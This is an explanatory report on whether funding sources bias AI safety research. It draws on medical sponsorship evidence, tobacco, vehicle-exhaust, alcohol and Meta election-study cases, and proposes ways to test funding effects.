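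Bak-Coleman's argument applies much more to some of the forum's members and their work than to others. A former OpenAI employee who evaluates OpenAI has a direct tie to the company, but an adviser shared by two non-profits does not. METR refuses money from AI companies and their staff, so it is further from the AI industry than his imaginary charity is from the oil industry. He gives no example of an evaluator that softened a finding to please a funder. An evaluator with no former AI staff would be easier to trust but might not know where to look for problems. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR.

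The oil comparison also assumes that donors want reassuring results. Many donors to AI safety think that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an evaluator hoping for another grant from them might be tempted to exaggerate a danger. A sceptic about catastrophic risk, such as Bak-Coleman, could reasonably count this as a conflict of interest too.

His argument about shared staff and funders is stronger. Evaluators who trained together and rely on the same donors may overlook the same problems, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR and Transluce both found little wrong at OpenAI, their findings would be worth less than two independent opinions. Evaluators from other fields, with other funders, would be a better check on their work than more organisations of the same kind.

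## Does the source of funding change research?

In medicine, studies funded by a product's maker are more likely to favour that product. There is less evidence on AI. Technology companies have funded many leading computer scientists, and company-linked research covers somewhat different topics from other research, but no published study seems to test directly whether funding changes findings in AI safety.

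### How could money affect a study?

Lisa Bero, who studies research bias at the University of Colorado, says bias can enter through a study's question, method, conduct or publication, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). For AI safety, it helps to combine method and conduct as design, and to add interpretation, because the same test score can look reassuring or alarming. Suppose a developer pays a team to study a monitor, a program that watches AI agents for misbehaviour.

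| Route | How the money could matter | What a reader of the paper can see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The team asks how well the monitor works, and nobody asks whether the company should run such agents | The question the team asked, but not those it passed over |
| Design | The team tests the monitor against weak attacks | The weakness, if the reader is an expert |
| Interpretation | The monitor catches 90% of attacks and the team calls it reliable | The number, and so perhaps the exaggeration |
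| Publication | The team publishes the one test the monitor passed and drops the two it failed | Nothing |

A company can benefit from all four routes without changing anyone's mind. Suppose five researchers test monitors with human-written attacks, and the monitors do well. Five others use attacks refined by another AI, and the monitors do badly. If the company funds the first five, its grantees will publish favourable papers, though they would have reached the same conclusions without its money. This is selection, the process that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. It would be influence if one of the researchers using AI-refined attacks switched to easier ones to win a grant.

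Both make funded papers look more favourable than unfunded ones, so a simple comparison cannot separate them.

### What medicine has found

The best summary of the medical evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh, Bero and three colleagues for Cochrane, which pools the results of health studies. The review, last updated in 2017, includes 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked.

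A risk ratio is the share of one group in which something happens, divided by the share in another group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was slightly higher, at 1.34, though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is so wide that it gives almost no information.

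These ratios do not prove that money distorted the results, because companies tend to pay for large trials of drugs that did well in small ones and so may sponsor more drugs that work. But Cochrane also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83. If 90 of every 100 independent studies drew conclusions that fitted their results, only about 75 sponsored ones would. Better drugs should improve both results and conclusions, so they cannot easily explain this gap. The gap suggests bias in interpretation, though the figure comes from only six papers.

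Sponsored trials did as well as the others on the usual checks of quality, such as whether chance decided which patients got the drug and whether the researchers had lost track of patients. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment.

These checks mostly look for errors within a trial, but a company can run an error-free trial of a question that suits its interests. For example, it might compare its new drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether the drug works better than the one they already prescribe. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. When the Cochrane review came out, Bero said researchers had no validated way to detect such subtle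 biases (University of Sydney, 2017).

The checks also miss much of what happens at publication. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in selective reporting of outcomes, but a reader can rarely tell from a paper what its authors left out. Company documents reveal more. Bero told the National Academies about 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which the company never published. In some of the published trials, the researchers had replaced their planned main outcome with another that gave a statistically significant result.

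Documents can sometimes separate influence from selection too. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two drafts of an article funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris with the published version. Company executives commented on the first draft, and the conclusions about secondhand smoke changed. The authors and the subject stayed the same, so selection cannot explain the change. But the company had already used selection when it sought "independent" consultants to write about secondhand smoke.

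Few sponsors leave such clear evidence of their influence, but they are often involved enough in the research to influence it. Bero described a sample of 200 industry-funded drug trials in which the sponsor helped design 92% of the trials, analyse the data in 73% and report the findings of 87%.

### The figure of 88

*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. About 31 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and 29 of these concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Reviews with industry ties were therefore about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion.

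BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* nevertheless reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to reach this conclusion. The 88 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds in two groups rather than the share of each group that reached the conclusion. The odds were 29 to 2 among the industry-linked reviews and 10 to 65 among the others, a ratio of about 94. Adjusting for article quality and other differences lowers it to 88. When nearly everyone in one group reaches the same conclusion, the odds ratio is much larger than the risk ratio, which compares the shares.

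A risk ratio of 7 is still far above anything in the Cochrane review. This may be partly because someone writing a review has more freedom than someone running a trial, since she decides which studies to believe and how to weigh them. The tobacco industry was also an extreme case. But much writing on AI policy is more like a review article than a drug trial, so the smaller ratio from drug trials may understate how much funding affects it.

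### Which questions get asked

In 2018, Bero, Alice Fabbri and their colleagues also published a review of 36 studies on how industry sponsors affect the choice of research questions. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and found that industry tends to favour products and processes it can sell. Seven used internal company documents and found that some companies had tried to reshape whole fields to support their legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers generally recognised the risk of sponsor influence.

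According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, for example, 40% of the projects sponsored by the food industry in one study concerned lack of exercise, and only 10% concerned highly processed food. Lack of exercise is bad for people, and every project may have been sound, but someone who read them all could still get the wrong idea of why people become ill.

Researchers disagree about how much companies distort research agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites authors who found no significant skew in universities' research. It also criticises the methods used on both sides, because researchers who are interviewed may not know what influenced their choice of topic.

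Joint funding may reduce a sponsor's influence on research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. This is mildly encouraging for joint programmes in AI safety. But public funders may have joined trials whose outcomes were harder to predict, in which case the second funder did not cause the difference.

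### What researchers have measured in AI

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, an early count of company funding, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) went through the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had at some point received money from a large technology company. They lacked the information for another 118, so the confirmed share of the whole group is 29%. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received such money.

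Other writers tend to quote a higher figure. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, says that 97% of ethics faculty had received funding from or worked for a large technology company. That is 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories. It excludes 16 others and counts a student internship the same as a research grant. Both figures predate ChatGPT and cover four elite universities. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the findings of funded and unfunded professors, so their count shows only an opportunity for influence.

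A count of papers gives a much lower figure. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that companies had funded 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022. The two results are compatible because the first study counts any professor who has ever won a company grant, while the second counts only papers that acknowledge company money. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that 12% of company-funded papers became highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies pick better researchers or because their money buys bigger experiments, but neither explanation is evidence of whether the findings favour the company.

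Acknowledgements probably also miss a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the papers, an author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journal's rules would require them to disclose, but a reader could identify a tie in only 20% of the papers. Among papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

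Bak-Coleman and colleagues define a tie broadly, and the most common kind was having worked with a company's employees. Someone who wrote one paper with a Google scientist three years ago is in a very different position from someone whose laboratory depends on Google's money. But the search also missed ties. A check of journal editors' CVs showed that public data revealed only 14% of the years in which these editors had company funding.

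Ties to companies were common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. This pattern directs attention to users and away from the product, as does the food industry's preference for studies of exercise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers whose interests already suited them.

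Similar gaps in disclosure occur in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent policy article did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. More than 150 philosophers signed an open letter asking journals to require authors to disclose ties to the AI industry, according to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*.

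The study closest to AI safety, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compares research from companies and universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used an AI model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

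However, the universities' share was only 6%. The gap also varies by subject. After adjustment for shared authorship, misinformation accounted for about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers. Relative to their output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors. They also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12%. These numbers give little sign that companies avoid inconvenient topics in general, though they may well avoid particular ones.

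Strauss and colleagues compared employers, not funders, so a university paper funded by Google counts as academic, which could hide some of the effect of company money. They also identified high-risk topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss papers that discuss addiction in other words. Above all, a count of topics cannot show whether a company-funded team would judge the same model safer than another team would.

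Evidence on whether funders affect what gets published is even harder to get, and nobody has counted the AI safety studies that a sponsor kept from publication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn in their earlier paper on industry influence that company scientists who see the results first can quietly change or abandon a project. The FrontierMath dispute showed how a contract can hide a funder.

### Did donors steer the field towards catastrophic risk?

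Critics also argue that a few rich philanthropists who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have shifted the field towards that risk and away from harms that people already suffer.

Strauss and colleagues blame the narrow focus of company research on commercial incentives and on "x-risk" ideology, a concern with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. They say this ideology spread through the companies and then into universities, through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. But they did not test this explanation or trace any grants. Commercial incentives alone might explain the narrow focus, because a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. The funders of Strauss and colleagues included the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also backs the AI Safety Fund.

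The pattern of giving is evidence that the source of funding changes research. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, provides most of the money, and much of the field's funding has gone to recruiting and training people. In this sense, the donors clearly meant to influence research.

Philanthropies can also change what researchers propose. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* cites a report in *The Atlantic* that academics had twisted their projects to fit the Mellon Foundation's focus on social justice. Its author, who discloses a grant from another foundation, thinks this kind of capture is more widespread than capture by AI companies. But Mellon dominates funding for the humanities, while computer scientists can apply to many other funders. Gnewuch and Ruas found that public and non-profit bodies had funded 51% of papers at the leading AI conferences. Donors to AI safety could perhaps steer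 that small field, but not AI research as a whole.

The donors reply that they paid for work others neglected, which is plausible. No frontier developer backed the 2015 grants, while the National Science Foundation and Amazon both later funded research on fairness. Coefficient Giving also prefers neglected problems, so its grants would be concentrated in those areas whether or not it has drawn anyone away from other work.

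The two sides mostly disagree about what the grantees would have done without the funding. A fellowship on deceptive AI diverts a researcher who would otherwise have studied bias in medical software, but it adds to safety research if she would otherwise have worked on advertising. Nobody seems to have collected the data that would settle this. Donors have surely changed how many people work on catastrophic risk, but the evidence that they reduced work on other harms is weak.

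The Cochrane review of medical studies did not measure bias from charitable money, because charities and governments sponsored most of the studies in its comparison group. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that the evidence of harm is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' financial conflicts, and compares industry money to a megaphone for the sponsor's interests. Donors with no product to sell can also use money to amplify their beliefs, but it is unknown whether this distorts findings about AI in either direction.

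### How could someone test it?

The effects of funding on research have been easier to study in medicine. Most clinical trial reports declare who paid for the trial, and trials of the same kind of treatment are often similar enough to combine, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. AI safety papers disclose less about their funding and use tests that differ widely from one another.

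One could get around this by comparing how teams rate competing products:

1. Collect papers that test the safety of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. Establish each team's funding from CVs and direct questions as well as from the papers, and record cash, credits and model access separately.
3. Hide the names of the authors, funders and models, and ask several readers to score how favourable the results and conclusions are to each model.
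4. Check whether teams with OpenAI money rate OpenAI's models higher, relative to Anthropic's, than teams with Anthropic money do.

A team that is optimistic about AI in general would rate both companies' models well, so its optimism would largely cancel out in the last step. If 60% of papers in one group and 76% in the other favoured a given company, as in the example from medicine, the study would need about 130 papers in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The field may not have that many papers yet.

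This design would still mix selection with influence, because OpenAI might fund people who already preferred its approach. Researchers could separate the two by comparing teams that fell just above and just below the cut-off in a grant competition. Among the Alignment Project's shortlisted teams, these were probably much alike, so if their topics or conclusions diverged over the next few years, the grant would be the likely cause. The institute would have to share its ranking with the researchers, who would need to combine several rounds or funds because each would have only a few teams near the cut-off.

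Funding's effect on how researchers interpret results is easier to study by experiment. Researchers running a study could recruit a few hundred others and tell a random half that a model's developer would soon offer them a real chance of a grant. All the participants would then read the same test results for that model and write a conclusion. Because the halves were chosen at random, any systematic difference between their conclusions would be due to the prospect of a grant. Funding's effect on study design is easier to check in AI than in medicine, because an independent team with the model's weights can repeat an experiment with harder attacks without recruiting patients.

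Unfunded researchers would not be a neutral standard in any of these comparisons. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* cites the philosopher Peter Königs, who argues that academic careers reward criticism of AI. A safety researcher may likewise get more attention for finding a danger than for finding none. A gap between funded and unfunded work would show that at least one group was biased, but finding out which would take repeated experiments.

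To study whether the source of funding affects what gets published, researchers could start with the lists of projects that funders have announced. They could follow each project to its end, count those that never produced a paper, and ask the teams why.

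## What happened when other industries paid for research on their own harms?

Tobacco companies, vehicle makers, alcohol companies and Meta have all paid for research into whether their products cause harm, with very different results. The tobacco industry's research council gave many scientists real freedom while serving the companies' lawyers. The Health Effects Institute, which vehicle makers and a government agency fund, confirmed air pollution findings that industry had attacked. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped a trial of moderate drinking because NIH staff had courted the alcohol companies that paid for it. Academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election published what they found, but Meta limited what they could study.

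Statistical studies of sponsorship compare many papers at once and can rarely show how the money influenced the research. These four cases left enough records to show who made which decision.

### The tobacco industry's research council

In January 1954 the main US cigarette companies bought advertisements in 448 newspapers with a combined circulation of 43 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Scientists had recently linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies titled the advertisement "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" and promised in it to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to have disinterested experts screen the proposals.

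According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded the chief executives of tobacco companies that it was better to support science than to shun it, because they could use it to sow doubt. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1993 it had given out more than $223 million in grants, all of it from the industry.

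Researchers could get this money in two ways. Most applicants went through a scientific advisory board of outside experts, which had 14 members by 1998, according to the Minnesota Daily. Others went through the companies' lawyers. Citing internal documents, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) that two law firms proposed "special projects" to the cigarette companies' top lawyers, who approved them without consulting the board. Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1978 that these projects were partly meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry.

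The council turned down Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University for a regular grant in 1981, and the lawyers then funded his research on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer. He also testified for the industry before Congress.

Grantees could apparently publish what they liked. Rothschild told the Los Angeles Times that he knew of no restrictions on his findings and that there was no quid pro quo. Carl Seltzer, formerly of Harvard, repeatedly received special project money and argued in public that smoking did not cause heart disease. He said the council had also supported research that went against the companies' interests. Both men may have been telling the truth, since the lawyers could get what they needed just by choosing which research to fund.

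The advisory board's independence seems to have been partly real, because it caused the companies trouble. In 1977 Pepples was alarmed to learn that the council had paid researchers to inject mice with tobacco smoke condensate to see whether tumours would grow. He feared what would happen if such work came out in court. The next year, however, he explained why the council was still worth having. A cigarette company needed to know the science, but a damaging result from its own laboratory could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit". He thought research that the council did in a "non-directed and independent fashion" carried less of that risk.

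In *When Researchers Accept Funding From the Tobacco Industry*, the biologist Gordon Sato, a member of the advisory board, defended the arrangement with a story. A dean tells the physician Semmelweis that the university can't accept certain people's money. Semmelweis replies that he has a machine in his basement that takes in dirty money at the top and lets it out clean at the bottom. Sato meant that how research money is used matters more than where it comes from. That is a fair defence of a good experiment on cells, but it does little to defend the council as a whole, because the companies could cite the good experiments as proof of their honesty while they used the special projects in court.

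The council's grantees found some evidence against smoking. But most of them worked on subjects that had little to do with its dangers, according to a review of *The Cigarette Papers*, a book about the leaked documents. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an analysis of the same documents in *JAMA*, concludes that scientific merit played little role in choosing projects. That conclusion is probably too sweeping for the grants that went through the advisory board, as Pepples's alarm about the mice suggests, but it fits the special projects well. In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), the historian Allan Brandt argues that the industry's whole campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest among academics, whom it needed to keep a scientific controversy alive.

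In 1997 a special master (a court-appointed lawyer who examines evidence) in Minnesota's lawsuit found that the companies had acted together to create a false controversy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tobacco Suit Reviewer Finds Industry Conspiracy*. The *Master Settlement Agreement*, which the companies signed with most US states in 1998, required the council to dissolve and barred the companies from reviving it "in any form". It also required them to put their litigation documents online and keep them there until 2010, except those they claimed were privileged or confidential.

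Plaintiffs and opponents of the industry brought many of these documents to light, and they may have picked the worst. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, later heard both sides in a nine-month trial. Her 2006 ruling contained more than 4,000 findings of fact and concluded that the companies had run an illegal racketeering enterprise, according to her 2016 opinion in the case, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*. She also found that lawyers had told scientists what research they should and should not do, in a passage of the ruling that Discover quotes in *Seven Days to Go*.

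### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and truck makers founded the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle exhaust. The two sides regularly fought over regulation, and each had reason to distrust studies the other had paid for. They agreed to each pay about half of the institute's core budget and to leave the science to the institute, which was separate from both. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired its first board.

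The institute divides its decisions between two committees of outside scientists. The research committee plans the programme and selects and oversees the projects. When a team finishes, its report goes to the review committee, which had no part in choosing the project and so has no earlier decision to defend. The review committee writes a commentary on the work's strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes the report and commentary together, regardless of which sponsor the findings favour, but does not recommend policies.

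A vehicle maker therefore cannot send its money to a favourite researcher, as the tobacco lawyers could. An error in either direction is also likely to upset one of the sponsors, because a study that exaggerated the harm from exhaust would cost the vehicle makers money, while one that understated it would make the EPA's rules look baseless.

The institute faced its best-known test over two studies it had not commissioned. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults and allowed for differences in smoking, weight, illness and exposure at work. *Particulate Matter Air Pollution* reports that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 47%. The second study used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults and found that deaths rose with the level of fine particles, those no more than 2.5 micrometres across.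 The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

Industry groups disputed the results. They argued that people in polluted cities might die younger for other reasons, such as poverty, and demanded the underlying data. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality and did not want to hand the records to opponents. Harvard and the American Cancer Society instead asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the team had access to the original data.

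Krewski's team first checked the data against the original records and repeated the original calculations. Its estimates were almost the same as those in the original papers. The gap in death rates between the most and least polluted places was 28% instead of 26% in the Six Cities study, and 18% instead of 17% in the Cancer Society study.

The team then tested whether confounding could explain the result. Confounding occurs when a third factor, such as poverty, is linked to both pollution and death and so creates a misleading association between them. The team added measures of income, poverty, unemployment and education to the analysis of the Cancer Society data, and none of them explained the association, according to *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment*. However, the team also found that sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was associated with deaths, and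 allowing for it weakened the link between particles and deaths. That link was stronger among people with less education.

These complications make the reanalysis more believable, since a team that wanted only to vindicate the EPA could have played them down. The institute also published enough detail that people with quite different aims could use it. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* uses figures from an appendix to the reanalysis to defend its author's own disputed study of passive smoking.

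Later work found similar results. *Long-term particulate matter exposure and mortality* reports that, with follow-up to 1998, an extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air was associated with 16% more deaths in the Six Cities study and 6% more in the Cancer Society study. Lepeule, Laden and colleagues extended the Six Cities study to 2009 in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (2012). Their team included Douglas Dockery, who had led the original study, so Krewski's reanalysis remains the more independent check. However, the reanalysis used the same participants and pollution readings as the original studies, so it could not correct for information that nobody had collected.

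The case is also a slightly easier test of industry funding than it looks, because vehicle makers were only one of the industries that stood to lose from limits on fine particles, and much of the pollution came from coal-fired power stations. A sponsor might have fought harder if its only product had been under study. Still, the institute kept both its sponsors, including the vehicle makers, after the reanalysis went against industry's position.

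### The trial of moderate drinking

In many studies, moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks than people who don't drink. This may be because alcohol protects the heart, or because moderate drinkers are richer and healthier to begin with. A randomised trial, which assigns people at random to drink or abstain, could distinguish between these explanations. The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial was designed to assign about 7,800 people at above-average risk of heart disease to have one drink a day or none, and to follow them for several years.

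Alcohol companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev and Heineken, agreed to provide much of the trial's $100 million, about two-thirds according to *The emperor has no clothes*. They paid through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that Congress created to raise private money for the agency. On paper, the foundation would collect the money, the NIH would choose the research team by its usual review, and the companies would have no say in the design or the results. The title page of the protocol by the trial's leader, Mukamal (2017), *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, names only the NIH's own alcohol research institute as a funder.

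Staff at that institute had undone the separation in 2013 and 2014, when they and outside scientists, including Kenneth Mukamal of Harvard, met industry representatives and presented the trial as a chance to show that moderate drinking was healthy. The NIH had not yet invited applications, and its rules forbid employees to solicit donations. The *New York Times* reported the meetings in March 2018. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* quotes a critic who thought that taking the industry's money was bad enough, but that a campaign by senior officials to solicit it stained the agency's reputation.

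The contact could bias the trial even if no company asked for a particular result. A scientist who needs $60 million or more from brewers has a reason to propose a design they will like. The trial was large enough to detect a heart benefit, but too small and too short to measure much of the cancer risk. It could therefore have produced an accurate paper on heart disease that brewers would quote for decades, while missing cancers that appeared after the trial ended. *The emperor has no clothes* describes research which concluded that soliciting the money had made the trial intrinsically biased, partly because the design avoided showing bad outcomes.

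The design also has an innocent explanation. Earlier evidence of a benefit mostly concerned heart disease and diabetes, so these were natural outcomes to test. A trial that could measure cancer would have needed many more people and years, and probably much more money. But because of the meetings, outsiders could not tell whether the scientists had chosen the design for these reasons or to please the donors.

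The contact also affected who got the grant. Mukamal had helped the institute's staff plan the trial before other scientists knew there would be a competition, which gave him a large advantage. An NIH advisory group found that some staff had hidden facts about their dealings with industry from their colleagues. Reviewers judging the application on its merits would not have known that part of the agency had, in effect, already chosen him.

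Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, set up that advisory group within days of the newspaper report. Three months later he ended the trial, which had barely begun. "So many lines have been crossed that people were frankly shocked," he said. The trial had no results yet, so the companies had not blocked a paper or changed a result.

The collapse mattered because the question was a good one. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* explains that none of the report's conclusions reached a high level of certainty, and that high certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial. The European Research Council has since funded one in Spain, which aims to enrol more than 10,000 drinkers and assign them to give up alcohol or drink moderately for four years, according to *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus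 moderation on clinical events*. This weakens the argument that only the industry would have paid for such a trial, though the public funding came years later.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In early 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to work with outside academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to study how its platforms affected Americans during that year's presidential election. The two sides appointed a rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to watch the project and report on whether Meta had captured it. Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings, held 41 interviews with members of the two research teams, and read drafts, emails and journal reviews. He described what he saw to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

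Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They controlled the design and interpretation, and an outside academic was the lead author of every paper. The team registered its plans in advance, which made it harder for anyone to drop an awkward question later. Meta's researchers could not tell their executives the results until a few weeks before publication. The academics say they had the final say over the conclusions, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's summary of *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs*.

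Meta kept control in other ways. It could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also declined to invent new features to see whether they would reduce polarisation, so the academics could test only changes such as showing posts in chronological order, hiding reshared posts or having people leave the platforms for a while. Meta let only people on its payroll handle the raw data, which excluded the academics because they had refused its money to remain financially independent. They read the code and watched on a shared screen while Meta's staff ran it.

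The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The algorithms strongly affected what people saw and how much they engaged with it, but changing them for three months did not shift political attitudes, Times Higher Education reported in *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*. People who saw no reshared posts learned less about politics, according to Wagner's introduction to the papers, which Meta quoted in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). The papers also found that liberals and conservatives saw very different political news.

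Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's public affairs, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that the platforms' key features do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious person had claimed they did. The academics also disagreed with Clegg, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. They had stopped Meta from publishing his statement before the papers, but they could not control what it said. Someone who reads only headlines will have seen Meta's version first, which called the research "independent". Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, counted 18 uses of that word in Meta's press release.

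The experiments were also a weak test of whether Facebook divides people. Wagner pointed out that an election campaign is probably the hardest time to reduce polarisation, and three months is short compared with years of use. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues added in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its feed around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news. Replacing the ordinary feed in the experiment may therefore have made less difference than it would have at another time.

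Wagner's own examples of Meta's influence are subtle. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experimental papers first, and told him these were the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed to the order, and experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal, but the recommendation could also be seen as a plan to make the first headlines harmless to Meta.

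In another case, a team asked Meta for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that Meta could have provided network data after all, since another team was using some. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders can't ask for information they don't know a company has. Sydney Von Arx made much the same point about the embedded evaluators at OpenAI.

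Wagner concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it was "independence by permission from Meta" and should not be a model for later projects. Both conclusions seem right. The academics wrote honest papers that they could not have written without Meta, but they depended on Meta, which could have refused any later study. Papers kept appearing long after the first results, including a working paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025).

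### What went with credible results?

| | Tobacco council | Health Effects Institute | Alcohol trial | 2020 election study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Cigarette companies | EPA and vehicle makers | Alcohol companies, about two-thirds; NIH | Meta, though it did not pay the academics |
| Who chose the projects | A scientific board, and separately the companies' lawyers | A research committee of outside scientists | NIH, after its staff and the lead scientist had courted donors | The academics, within limits set by Meta |
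| Who could publish | The grantees | The institute, with a commentary by a second committee | The researchers, but they had no results | The academics, after Meta's privacy and legal checks |
| What they found | Some evidence of harm, much unrelated work, and material for the industry's defence | The link between fine particles and deaths held | Nothing | Feeds changed what people saw but not their attitudes over three months |
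| How it ended | The 1998 settlement closed it | It continued | NIH stopped it in 2018 | Papers came out from 2023 |

Other scientists could largely trust the results of the reanalysis and the election study, though the election results apply to a narrower question than Meta suggested. The people who designed the research did not have to persuade the sponsor first. Outsiders who had not chosen the projects also examined the work and published their judgments. The Health Effects Institute's review committee did this for the reanalysis, and Wagner did it for the election study. The tobacco lawyers and the NIH staff worked in private until documents leaked or a reporter called.

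Some more familiar safeguards did not separate the good cases from the bad ones. Tobacco grantees could publish. The alcohol trial had public money, a respected government agency and an intermediary, while the election study had neither public money nor an intermediary. Mixed funding seems to have helped at the Health Effects Institute because the two sponsors had opposing interests. In the alcohol trial, the public sponsor's staff and the private sponsor both wanted the trial to go ahead.

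Among the AI programmes, the Alignment Project most resembles the Health Effects Institute, but its funders may score proposals, and its rules don't provide for a second committee to publish a review of the finished work. Embedded evaluators are more like the academics at Meta, because they can reach their own conclusions but only about what the developer lets them see.

Four cases cannot show that any of these features caused the good results. If half of all such partnerships had a feature that made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that both credible cases had it and both of the others lacked it. With 20 unrelated features of this kind, there would be a 72% chance that at least one followed this pattern.

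The cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because a court, a reporter or an official observer exposed how they worked, so partnerships that went well or badly without such exposure are missing. The stakes differed too. The cigarette companies faced lawsuits that could have ruined them, and might have corrupted even an institute with two committees and a government sponsor.

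## How does AI safety compare with large public research programmes?

In 2025, philanthropies alone gave AI safety about as much as the United States spent on the Human Genome Project in an average year, adjusted for inflation. But nobody runs AI safety research as a single programme, and companies own the most capable models it studies. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" or a "CERN" for AI safety usually want to change at least one of these facts.

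### Who wants a Manhattan Project or a CERN?

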